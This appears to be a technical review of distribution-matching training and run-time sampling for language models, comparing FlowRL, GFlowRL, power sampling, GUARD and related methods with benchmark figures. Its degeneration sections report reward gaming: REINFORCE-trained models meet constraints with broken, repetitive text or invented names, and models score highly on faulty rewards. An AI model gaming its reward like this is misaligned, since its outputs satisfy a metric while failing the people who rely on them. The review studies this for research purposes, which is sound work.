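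On GSM8K, the system trained a 1-billion-parameter model nearly 50 times as fast as VinePPO, the only other method with comparable accuracy. It was also 1.5 times as fast as an asynchronous method already optimized for speed, and 1.8 percentage points more accurate. Most of the speed comes from generating answers and training at the same time.

The loss works with some older samples, but results worsen when there are too many. In a summarization task, Bartoldson and colleagues varied the share of prompts for which training used only recent answers. The win rate of the trained model's summaries, measured with a reward model, was 80% at a share of 60%, 82% at 50%, and 67% at 40%.

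### A network that predicts log Z

Zhu and colleagues trained a small network to predict log Z from the prompt. It has three layers, and its input is the average of the language model's final hidden states over the prompt's tokens. The network and the policy learn together from the same loss. For an answer y with |y| tokens, the loss is

w · (log Z(x) + (1/|y|) · log(π(y|x)/a(y|x)) − 15 · r̂(y))²

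Here r̂ is the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The weight w corrects for the answer having been sampled from an earlier version of the model, and clipping keeps it close to 1. Zhu and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by length because the gradients otherwise exploded on long answers, which ran up to about 8,000 tokens.

They trained Qwen2.5 models on math, and for programming they trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The math rows in the table give average accuracy on six benchmarks. Every accuracy figure is an average over 16 tries per problem.

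| Test | Before training | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 7B model | 23.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Math, 32B model | 22.7% | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, accuracy | 30.7% | 32.8% | 35.1% | 37.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@16 | 49.5% | 52.3% | 54.5% | 56.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 887 | 1314 | 1403 | 1549 |
| HumanEval+ | 80.9% | 80.1% | 82.3% | 83.3% |

FlowRL had the best result in every row. Its lead was smaller with the 7B model, where it scored 10 points below GRPO on AMC 2023, one of the six math benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of FlowRL's solutions to AIME problems nearly twice as high as PPO's.

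Removing the weight w lowered the 7B math average from 35.6% to 26.7%. This drop is surprisingly large because w stays close to 1 and, in theory, trajectory balance does not need a weight. An inaccurate log Z may partly explain the drop, since it does more harm with older answers.

### The case against the network

In July 2026, 16 months after Bartoldson and colleagues, Liu and colleagues proposed replacing FlowRL's network with the average log-weight of each prompt's answers. They argue that a new network cannot learn log Z in the few hundred steps reinforcement learning usually takes, whereas the policy starts from a well-trained model and needs only small changes.

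To test this, they replaced the network's output with random noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, similar to its outputs during training. The 7B model's average math accuracy was 36.19% with noise and 35.61% with the network, so the network apparently contributed nothing useful.

The loss formula suggests a more specific explanation. In any group with both right and wrong answers, r̂ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the reward term has a standard deviation of 15. The log-probability term is usually tiny after division by length. The best baseline is therefore close to zero, and adding the noise raises the mean square of the multiplier by less than 1%. Normalizing the rewards had already left little for an estimate of log Z to correct, so the experiment is weak evidence about methods that use raw rewards.

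The result also did not hold for the 32B model, where accuracy was 44.7% with noise and 48.4% with the network. In another comparison with the 7B model, replacing log Z with a constant gave an accuracy of only 25.3%. Noise contains no more information about a prompt than a constant does, so the constant's value or some other difference between the runs must explain the gap between the two.

Liu and colleagues also examined the public log of a FlowRL training run. The size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps, while with GRPO and GFlowRL it never exceeded 6.2. They attribute the large gradients to the network that estimates log Z. But log Z enters the policy's gradient only as an added term in the multiplier, and values near 0.5 cannot make the gradient a million times larger. Either the network's outputs were sometimes far outside their usual range, or something else contributed,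 such as extreme log-probabilities or the network's own gradients.

### Results without the network

GFlowRL also clips the multiplier to limit the influence of outliers. The lower limit is tighter than the upper one, which Liu and colleagues say allows larger increases in the probability of undersampled correct answers. But in their formula, a negative multiplier raises an answer's probability, so the tighter lower limit restricts these increases.

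The table gives average accuracy on the six math benchmarks. The two Qwen3 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 22.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 75.8% | 82.4% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | did not converge | did not converge |
| FlowRL with noise | 36.2% | 44.7% | – | – |
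| GFlowRL without clipping | 37.0% | – | – | – |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 50.4% | 78.3% | 83.4% |

GFlowRL did best in every column, but most of its lead over FlowRL on the 7B model disappears without clipping. The comparison is also uneven, because the GRPO and FlowRL figures for the two Qwen2.5 models are Zhu and colleagues' published results, from training with 8 answers per prompt. Liu and colleagues report training with 16 and using different sampling settings for the tests.

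GFlowRL's clearest advantage is stability. It trained both mixture-of-experts models, and the settings from the 30-billion-parameter model also worked for the 235-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, GFlowRL scored about one point higher after 30 steps than GRPO did after 100. The short run makes it hard to predict how accuracy or diversity would change with longer training.

In programming, GFlowRL raised the 7B model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench to 38.6% and its Codeforces rating to 1646, both slightly above FlowRL's results. A 14B model trained with GFlowRL reached a rating of 2048, compared with 1904 for FlowRL and 1936 for DeepCoder, which started from the same model and used an improved version of GRPO.

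Liu and colleagues also gave the two 14B models 408 Codeforces problems, with 16 tries at each. The GFlowRL model solved 257 problems and DeepCoder solved 151, including only two that the GFlowRL model missed. The gap seems large for a difference of 112 rating points. In one published example DeepCoder never produced a program, so unfinished answers may account for part of the gap.

### Dividing by length changes the target

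Both FlowRL and GFlowRL divide an answer's log-probability by its length, which changes the distribution that gives zero loss. Liu and colleagues derive the new one:

π(y|x) = a(y|x) · exp(|y| · (r(y)/β − c))

The constant c replaces log Z, but because it is multiplied by |y|, it no longer cancels between answers of different lengths. If r/β − c is 0.01 for correct answers, a correct answer of 100 tokens becomes 2.7 times as likely as under the base model, and one of 400 tokens becomes 55 times as likely. Liu and colleagues consider this distortion mild because answers to the same prompt usually have similar lengths.

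Even if every answer has the same length, L tokens, the formula gives the tilted target for β/L, which is much sharper than the one for β, as with DMPO's per-token averages. With GFlowRL's default of 1/β = 8 and answers of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer's weight is multiplied by exp(8000), so the target is in practice the filtered target. This may be why accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% when Liu and colleagues varied 1/β from 1 to 15.

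As in DMPO, the division also weakens the pull toward the target's proportions. If a 1,000-token answer has become 22,000 times as likely as under the base model, that adds only 0.01 to the multiplier, whereas a right answer adds 8 more than a wrong one. The update is therefore close to GRPO's reward minus the group average and does little to restore the balance between two correct answers. A language model nevertheless rated the variety of GFlowRL's solutions at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for FlowRL and 1.2 for GRPO. Because the matching term is so weak, other differences in training may have contributed.

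GFlowRL's printed formula for the average log-weight omits the division by length that appears in the loss. As a result, the multipliers in a group no longer average to zero once the policy moves away from the base model. If the code follows the printed formulas, this mismatch could also help explain why clipping matters so much.

### When the policy's own probabilities are unknown

All of these estimators need log π(y|x), which an ordinary language model can compute in one pass but a masked diffusion language model cannot. A masked diffusion model starts with every token hidden and reveals tokens in any order, using a predicted distribution for each hidden position. The probability of a finished text is therefore a sum over all orders, and 20 tokens revealed one at a time have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

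Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Tilt Matching*, a paper presented at the ICML conference, avoid both this sum and Z. Their method still aims at the tilted target, but it trains the predictions for hidden tokens instead of comparing the probabilities of whole texts. It approaches the target in stages, raising 1/β from zero by a small amount h each time:

1. Sample finished texts from the current model and compute their rewards.
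2. Hide random tokens in each text.
3. Train the model to predict the hidden tokens, giving each text the weight exp(h · r).
4. Use the new model for the next stage, until the values of h add up to the desired 1/β.

In the four-answer example, answers B and C start with "Let", so the base model predicts "Let" for a hidden first word with probability 0.45. Raising 1/β from 0 to 2 in a single stage multiplies the weight of every correct answer by 7.39. "Let" then has a total weight of 3.33, and "Suppose" has 0.87. Training on the weighted texts raises the predicted probability of "Let" to 3.33/4.19 ≈ 0.79, which equals its share under the tilted target.

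The calculation divides by Z, but the algorithm doesn't need to estimate Z. The model's predictions for a hidden position always add up to 1, so weighted training finds the right proportions automatically. The method works for partly hidden texts because the rule for hiding tokens depends only on the finished text and is the same for the base model and the target. Chen and colleagues prove that exact training at each stage gives the correct tilted predictions, and that the loss limits the forward KL from the stage's target to the model.

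Small stages keep the weights from varying too much, since a few heavily weighted texts could otherwise dominate training and cause collapse. Chen and colleagues also mix the model's current predictions into the training target. A text with zero reward would normally still pull the model toward its own hidden tokens, but with this change it has no effect on average. The change works much like a baseline, and they prove that it reduces the variance of the gradient when h is small enough. Errors can still build up across stages, because each stage reweights the model that the previous one produced.

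Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They report strong gains on Sudoku and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a total. They describe the results on the math benchmarks MATH500 and GSM8K as competitive with earlier reinforcement-learning methods. The conference abstract of *Discrete Tilt Matching* is more favorable about MATH500, listing it among the tests with higher accuracy and less computation.

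## Training once or sampling at run time

Fine-tuning toward a target amortizes computation by doing most of it in advance, so each later text takes a single pass through the model. The alternative is to leave the base model unchanged and use extra computation for every text. The choice depends mainly on how rare the target's texts are under the base model and how many of them the user needs.

### Sampling from the target without training

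For a filtered target, rejection sampling draws texts from the base model until one passes the filter. For other targets, it keeps each drawn text x with a probability proportional to P(x)/a(x), scaled so that it always keeps the texts with the largest ratio. The kept texts are exact samples from the target. The average number of draws per kept text is the largest value of p(x)/a(x), which is 1/Z for a filter.

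Rejection sampling can need few draws per accepted text. When the target is 50% biographies of women, no text is more than 6.8 times as likely under the target as under the base model. Rejection sampling would keep every biography of a woman and 8% of the others, reaching 50% with about 6.8 draws per accepted text. The model that Khalifa and colleagues trained toward this target produced only 37% biographies of women.

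Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts with one text and repeatedly changes it. In the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, each step proposes a new text, for example by rewriting the current one from a random position onward. The algorithm accepts the proposal with a probability that depends on the two texts' target weights and on how likely each is to be proposed from the other, and Z cancels out of this probability. The distribution of the resulting text approaches the target as the number of steps grows, but Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* that the theory offers no concrete test of when to stop.

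Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) generates many texts in parallel. It weights each unfinished text by how well it fits the target so far, and from time to time it drops texts with low weights and copies those with high weights. If a test applies only to finished texts, all the weights stay equal until the end, so copying doesn't help. SMC then needs an estimate of ψ, the average weight of a prefix's completions. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to provide this estimate.

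| Method | Cost per text | Exactness | New prompt | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1/Z draws for a filter | Exact | Full cost again | Change the test |
| MCMC | Many rewrites, one after another | Exact only in the limit | Full cost again | Change the weights |
| SMC | Many texts in parallel | Exact only in the limit | Full cost again | Change the weights |
| Trained model | One draw | Approximate | One draw, if training generalizes | Train again |

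### When training pays for itself

Korbak and colleagues give the frequency of "amazing" in GPT-2's texts as one in 10,000, so rejection sampling needs 10,000 draws for each text with the word. Their tuned model needs about two, because half of its texts contain the word. Reaching that point took about 1 million training samples at a batch size of 256, and only with the baseline that reduces gradient noise. For n texts with the word, the two costs are equal when

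10,000 · n = 1,000,000 + 2 · n

which gives n ≈ 100. For 1,000 texts, rejection sampling takes 10 million draws and the tuned model about 1 million, nearly all of them in training.

In general, the break-even point in texts generated is the number of training samples divided by the draws saved per text, (1/s − 1/m), where s is the base model's pass rate and m is the tuned model's. It depends heavily on s. If s is one in 217, the rate Khalifa and colleagues observed for the same word, the break-even point is about 4,650 texts.

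If half of the base model's texts already pass, rejection sampling needs two draws per accepted text on average. Even a perfect tuned model saves only one of them, so training on 1 million samples would break even after 1 million texts. If only half of the tuned model's texts passed, training would never break even. Training might need far fewer samples when good texts are already common, but with 10,000 samples it would still take at least 10,000 texts to break even. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, likewise advise using rejection sampling without training when the base model's texts pass often enough.

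These figures count only generated texts. Each training sample also requires a backward pass and a calculation of its probability under the base model. If a training sample therefore took three times as much compute as an ordinary draw, the first break-even point would move from 100 texts to 300. The calculation also assumes the outputs are equally good, although the tuned model, unlike rejection sampling, only approximates the target distribution.

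Training is less worthwhile when the target changes often. Suppose someone needs 50 texts for each of 20 words, all as rare as "amazing". Rejection sampling takes 10 million draws, while training a separate model for each word takes 20 million. Training makes more sense when many prompts share the same target, because one model can serve them all if it generalizes to new prompts.

### Likely sentences without a search

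Hu and colleagues compared a trained sampler with common run-time methods on sentence continuation. The base model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the prompts were 1,000 short passages from web pages. They used the tempered target, a(x)^(1/T), which favors sentences that are likely as a whole. For each prompt, they drew eight sentences from the GFlowNet-trained model, recorded the highest log-probability among them under the base model, and measured how much the sentences differed in meaning.

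The strongest alternative was diverse beam search. Ordinary beam search extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the most likely ones, and the diverse version also penalizes similarity between them. At low values of T, the GFlowNet model produced sentences that were more likely than those from diverse beam search. With five times as many beams as the model had samples, the search produced sentences about as likely as the model's, but clearly less varied.

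The fivefold figure does not include training. Beam search also looks for the most likely sentences rather than sampling from the target, so the test shows a good balance of likelihood and variety but not an accurate match to the target. The target itself favors short sentences because each additional token lowers the probability, and one of the published continuations is just "Please share."

### Why training leaves a gap

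Most tuned models don't fully match their target distributions, because gradients are noisy and networks have limited capacity. A filtered target, which gives wrong answers zero probability, is even harder to match because the softmax gives every wrong answer some probability.

Kim and colleagues proved that the obstacle goes beyond the softmax. Unless P = NP, some base models and yes/no tests are quick to compute but produce a filtered target that no quick left-to-right model can match exactly. In their example, the base model writes a hard logical puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the test checks the solution. Under the filtered target, a puzzle has positive probability only if it has a solution. If a quick model matched this target, one could quickly check whether any given puzzle is solvable by computing the model's probability of writing it, which is impossible unless P = NP.

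The proof depends on the difference between zero and a tiny positive probability, so it does not rule out a close approximation, whereas Lin and colleagues' result does. Kim and colleagues conclude that strict guarantees generally need a run-time step as well as training.

### Filtering the trained model

Their method, GUARD, trains a policy π toward the filtered target with DPG and then draws from π until a text passes the test. Every output passes, and far fewer draws fail than with the base model. If π′ is the distribution of the texts that pass, then

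KL(p||π) = KL(p||π′) − log(acceptance rate)

The first term on the right is the error that remains after filtering, and the second measures the extra sampling that filtering requires. Both are at least zero, so lowering the forward KL limits both. With the base model as π, the four-answer example has a forward KL of 0.69, all of it from the second term, because filtering leaves no error. The nearly collapsed policy, with A at 0.02, B at 0.90, C at 0.07 and D at 0.01, has a forward KL of 0.42. The second term accounts for 0.02 of this, and the other 0.40 is error that remains after filtering because B is still much too common.

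In one experiment, Gemma-2B wrote 30-token texts that had to contain "amazing". Training on 800,000 samples raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, which reduced the average number of draws per accepted text from 435 to 2.4. Training therefore requires fewer samples overall if more than about 1,850 texts are needed. In the other experiment, a GPT-2 model had to write happy endings for stories with gloomy openings, and training raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306.

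DPG worked best when it started with a prompt that asked for the word "amazing", so that early batches contained many useful texts. Using the prompt alone, without training, also raised the acceptance rate, but it distorted the texts. "Amazing" usually appeared near the beginning, whereas in exact samples it could appear almost anywhere. The overlap in five-word phrases between texts was 0.156 with the prompt alone, 0.040 after training and 0.032 for exact samples.

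GUARD's filter cannot correct wrong proportions among the texts that pass. Quasi-rejection sampling, which Eikema and colleagues introduced, can do so at a higher cost. It draws a text x from a proposal q, such as a tuned model, and keeps it with probability

min(1, P(x) / (c · q(x)))

The constant c sets the trade-off between accuracy and compute. If c is at least as large as every ratio P(x)/q(x), the method is ordinary rejection sampling and its output follows the target exactly. A smaller c keeps more draws, but texts with a ratio above c remain too rare. The total variation distance from the target is at most the total probability that the target assigns to those texts. The user can estimate this bound from samples of q, whereas MCMC lacks this kind of check.

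Exact sampling from the filtered target with the nearly collapsed policy as the proposal requires c = 5, because the policy so rarely produces D, and keeps one draw in ten. Lowering c to about 2.1 reduces the number of draws per sample to 4.5 and gives probabilities of 0.64 for B, 0.32 for C and 0.05 for D, which is much closer to the target than the policy's own distribution. However, the base model needs only two draws per exact sample, so training made the proposal worse. A policy that is right 94% of the time, with B, C and D in the correct proportions, would need 1.06 draws per exact sample.

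Eikema and colleagues tested the method on the target in which every biography is about a scientist and half are about women. They used the DPG model from Khalifa and colleagues as the proposal distribution.

| Sampler | Draws per text | Scientists | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPG model alone | 1 | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| Quasi-rejection, 10% accepted | 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| Quasi-rejection, 0.1% accepted | 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |

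Ten draws per text remove most of the visible error, but the total variation distance was still 0.27, so the sampler must have had many of the proportions within each group wrong. The last row is hard to justify, because rejection sampling from the base model would give exact samples with about 360 draws each and no training. Women scientists make up 0.14% of the base model's biographies and 50% of the target, a factor of about 360.

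Kim and colleagues also tried a version of Metropolis–Hastings that proposes whole texts from the trained model. Each step takes at least as much computation as one complete run of GUARD, and the method converged very slowly.

### Power sampling and reinforcement learning

Since 2025, several groups have argued that run-time sampling can replace reinforcement learning for reasoning. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled from the power distribution, proportional to a(x)⁴ in their main experiments, which is Hu and colleagues' tempered target with T = 0.25. Their method needs only the base model's own probabilities, without a checker, reward model or training.

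Their sampler writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it takes ten Metropolis–Hastings steps. Each step rewrites the answer from a random position onward, then accepts or rejects the change. The table compares the sampler with GRPO training on math problems. The "low temperature" column sharpens each token's distribution separately, which requires no extra computation.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
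|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (code) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval (code) | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

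Power sampling came close to GRPO on math and beat it on code, which the GRPO model was not trained on. With many tries per MATH500 problem, power sampling also solved as many problems as the base model, while the GRPO model solved fewer.

Most of the gain in single-try accuracy comes from simply lowering the temperature, which accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. GRPO barely improved Phi-3.5-mini on math and made it worse at code, so outperforming the GRPO-trained version is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

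The power distribution also helps only if likely answers tend to be correct. In the four-answer example, the most likely answer, A, is wrong, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing increases its probability from 50% to 88%. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that the gain in accuracy depends on how strongly the model's log-probability, which is the reward in this target, correlates with the true reward.

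### What the sampler costs

On MATH500, where answers averaged 679 tokens, Karan and Du's sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Each rewrite covers, on average, half of the answer so far, so this factor grows with length and would exceed 100 for an 8,000-token answer at the same block size. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that choosing positions uniformly wastes many rewrites on positions where the next token is nearly certain. Their sampler concentrates rewrites on positions where the model is unsure.

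*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) used sequential Monte Carlo instead. This suits the power distribution because the model gives every unfinished text a probability. The sampler draws each token at low temperature, which ignores how certain the model will be about later tokens, and weights the unfinished texts to correct for this.

In the earlier example of two-word answers, A and D open with "Suppose" and B and C with "Let". Suppose the target is formed by squaring the probability of each answer. Sharpening the first word alone gives "Suppose" a probability of 60%, but the target requires 69%. To correct this, each first word is weighted by the sum of the squared probabilities of the words that could follow it. This sum is 0.83 for "Suppose", which nearly always leads to A, and 0.56 for "Let", where the probability is split more evenly between B and C. These weights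 raise the share of "Suppose" from 60% to exactly 69%. With a limited number of texts, the correction is only approximate.

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this sampler took 1.46 times as long as ordinary generation, compared with 18.2 times for Metropolis–Hastings. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 76.1% compared with 74.8%. But the time ratios measure only waiting time, and the sampler wrote 64 candidate answers at once. An idle graphics processor can do this easily, but on a busy server, where other users could have used the same capacity, the sampler takes up much closer to 64 times the computing capacity of ordinary generation.

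### Harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a much larger gap between power sampling and reinforcement learning. They used Karan and Du's sampler with the same exponent and a limit of 8,192 tokens, and compared it with a stronger baseline, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
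|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. In Karan and Du's results for the two Qwen models, it recovered 61% to 70%, measured from a low-temperature sampling baseline. Stronger reinforcement learning and different base models may both contribute to the difference. Power sampling also did not improve coverage. With eight tries per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 without it.

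On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Language models usually assign high probability to repeated text, so sharpening may favor it. Ten steps per block may also be too few for the sampler to get close to its target on long answers.

A second experiment suggests that the target is at least part of the problem. Wherever the base model and the trained model had different most likely tokens, Zhang and colleagues inserted the trained model's token, and they sampled every other token from the base model. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems. Inserting the base model's most likely token at such positions recovered much less. Reinforcement learning had therefore trained the model to produce some tokens that the base model ranked lower, which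 sharpening is unlikely to do.

### Training a model to replace the sampler

Where power sampling helps, fine-tuning can avoid repeating its extra computation for every answer. Tomihari and Sato generate answers with a power sampler once, then fine-tune the model on them with supervised training. Since the answers come approximately from the target, this lowers the forward KL without the importance weights that DPG needs. In some experiments, the resulting models matched or outperformed power sampling with much less computation per answer.

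*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses the model being trained to generate candidates for sequential Monte Carlo, and a frozen copy of the original model to weight them. It then trains the model on these weighted answers. On 250 MATH500 problems, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one low-temperature answer and 79.2% with a 16-candidate sampler. The trained model scored 78.4% with one answer, achieving 94% of the sampler's gain. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 points.

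Training used 9,600 answers, and each later question needs one answer instead of 16. Counting only generations, the answers saved equal those used in training after 640 questions. Most of the rare-word tasks need far more questions to reach that point. The number is lower here because training was so short and because the model, though trained on grade-school problems, also improved on the competition problems in MATH500.

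The trained model achieved this without matching the power distribution. Its estimated divergence from that target fell by only 22%, so the result is much weaker evidence of distribution matching than the accuracy suggests.

The benefit over methods that use less compute also varies by model. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many kinds of training, even with rewards unrelated to correctness. With Qwen3-8B-Base, training raised MATH500 accuracy at a temperature of 1 from 65.5% to 78.3%, but lowering the untrained model's temperature raised it to 78.5%. The trained Qwen3-14B-Base scored 84.0% at a temperature of 1, and the untrained model scored 82.0% at its better temperature, a difference smaller than the standard error of about 2.9 points.

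## Resistance to degeneration, and its limits

A fine-tuned model can degenerate in several ways. It may write broken text, such as one phrase repeated throughout an answer, or give the same fluent answer again and again. It may lose abilities unrelated to the new task, or score highly on a faulty reward with answers that nobody wants. A target built from the base model discourages broken text and repetition. It protects much less against lost abilities, because it covers only the training prompts, and little against a faulty reward, because the reward is part of the target.

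### Seventeen constraints on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC on 17 hard constraints, starting from the small GPT-2 model. Nine constraints required a particular word, four required any word from a topic list, and four required a classifier to put the text in a class such as "very positive". There were three baselines:

- REINFORCE, with a reward for meeting the constraint
- REINFORCE, with the target weight P(x) as the reward
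- PPO, with a KL penalty toward GPT-2 that adjusted its own strength during training

Plain REINFORCE quickly learned to meet the constraints but produced broken text. When the required word was "Wikileaks", its samples were ungrammatical strings that repeated the word many times. REINFORCE with P(x) as the reward produced fluent text with no variety. In the "very positive" task, all 10,000 of its samples were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism. PPO produced that sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples and another 3,560 times, so two sentences made up 80% of its output. PPO lost variety in this way in five of the 17 experiments.

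The baseline with P(x) as its reward uses the same weights as GDC, but the average of P(x) is highest for a policy that always writes the text with the largest weight. In the four-answer example with the filtered target, the first step of this baseline changes B's score by +0.056, C's by +0.005 and D's by −0.003, even though D is correct. DPG divides the same weights by the policy's probabilities, which removes the advantage of answers that are already common. So putting the base model's probabilities into the reward does not prevent collapse if training maximizes that reward.

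GDC stayed closest to GPT-2, came closest to the filtered target and produced the most varied samples, but it met its constraints less often. Its average was slightly below PPO's and was still rising, short of 100%, when training stopped. Khalifa and colleagues point out that perfect compliance is trivial for a model that always writes the same sentence. They compared vocabulary using only texts that met the constraints, so GDC could not look more varied by ignoring them. However, GDC trained on batches of 2,048 texts, while REINFORCE and PPO used 256, and the larger batches may account for some of its stability.

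### How PPO could repeat itself despite the penalty

KL-penalized PPO also has a target distribution, which does not favor repetition. With a yes/no reward, the tilted target keeps the base model's proportions among all texts that pass. One sentence could make up 44% of the target's passing texts only if it also made up 44% of GPT-2's. The collapse must therefore have come from training, like the early loss of entropy that Go and colleagues observed with the reverse KL.

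The penalty limits the total distance from GPT-2, so it only weakly limits repetition of a sentence that GPT-2 already writes fairly often. PPO adjusted the penalty to keep the KL near 6. The two sentences it repeated most look like stock text from news websites, which GPT-2 may have learned to copy. If each made up one in 7,000 of GPT-2's texts, a policy that wrote them as often as PPO did, and otherwise wrote like GPT-2, would have a KL of about 6.

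Khalifa and colleagues also compared GDC with two other ways of controlling sentiment. PPLM adjusts GPT-2's internal activations during generation, and CTRL is a 1.6-billion-parameter model that follows control codes. For positive sentiment, GDC's texts had a perplexity of 13.5, compared with 29.3 for PPLM and 26.8 for CTRL at its recommended settings. However, 78% of CTRL's texts were positive, compared with 56% of GDC's. They measured perplexity with a small GPT-2 model, which favors GDC because GDC started from the same kind of model.

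Even a model that matched the target perfectly would be only as fluent as the base model, and would make the same kinds of mistakes. One of the published GDC biographies introduces an American actress and beauty-pageant contestant, then calls her "he".

### Translation, summaries and code

*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extended DPG to models that respond to prompts. In conditional DPG, each prompt has its own filtered target and Z. The algorithm samples several answers to a prompt, estimates Z from their importance weights, and divides the update by this estimate. Without the division, a prompt with a pass rate of 50% would count 50 times as much as one with a pass rate of 1%.

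The researchers used T5-small, a text-to-text model, for translation and summarization. French translations had to use digits for numbers, such as "2" for "two". Summaries had to include at least four names, all from the article, a requirement Go and colleagues also used in later experiments. The researchers used GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, to complete Python functions from their opening lines, and the functions had to compile.

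| Task | Conditional DPG | REINFORCE | PPO with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Met the constraint 70% of the time, up from 0.6%, with almost no loss of quality | Added all the digits at the end of the sentence | Hardly changed |
| Summaries | Included more names, and more of them were correct | Added many irrelevant or invented names | Hardly changed |
| Code | 65% compiled, up from about 40%, with similar length and complexity | Wrote shorter functions | Wrote simple, very repetitive functions |

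The summaries from conditional DPG also became more similar to human-written ones, like those of Go and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues suggest this happened because the original model had mentioned too few names. When they replaced the separate values of Z with one shared value, training on summaries became less stable, and the policy eventually began to drift from its target again. The shared value did less harm in the code task, where pass rates varied less between prompts.

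The filtered target also favors short functions, though less strongly than REINFORCE does. If each line has a 10% chance of containing an error, a two-line function compiles 81% of the time and a ten-line function 35%. Filtering then multiplies the ratio of two-line to ten-line functions by 2.3. The target limits this shift, whereas a policy that only maximizes the compile rate can keep shortening its functions. None of these tests checked whether the functions worked.

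The PPO results are weaker evidence against KL penalties in general. In two tasks, PPO failed because it barely moved from the base model, and a smaller penalty might have given a better balance.

### Abilities outside the training task

The title of Korbak and colleagues' paper mentions catastrophic forgetting, but their tests measured quality on the trained tasks. A model can also lose unrelated abilities. A target for arithmetic prompts does not specify how the model should answer history questions, and training on arithmetic changes parameters that both kinds of answer depend on. (GDC's experiments without prompts did not have this gap, because the target covered everything the model wrote.)

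Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. They measured the drop in accuracy on the other tasks, on competition math and on two safety tests. One method, self-SFT, fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers. This is filtered fine-tuning, which aims at the filtered target. GRPO caused hardly any drop, while self-SFT caused a much larger one for a similar gain on the trained task. A lower learning rate reduced both the drop and the gain.

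GRPO did about as well without its KL penalty, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute GRPO's advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers from the current version of the model. In further tests, fine-tuning on answers regenerated at the start of each epoch caused much less forgetting than using answers from the original model throughout.

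They also simulated forgetting with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and a policy that was itself a mixture of two curves. Training with the forward KL reduced the policy's overlap with the old curve by 0.12, while the reverse KL left that overlap almost intact. But the forward-KL training data came only from the new curve, so a policy that matched those data exactly would have kept nothing of the old one. The simulation is therefore not evidence against using the forward KL with a target that includes old knowledge.

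Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a conclusion more favorable to distribution matching. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to label even digits with any even number and odd digits with any odd number, so many distributions over the labels were fully correct. The KL between the original and tuned networks on the digit task predicted how much worse the network became at recognizing clothing, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). In experiments with language models, R² was 0.71.

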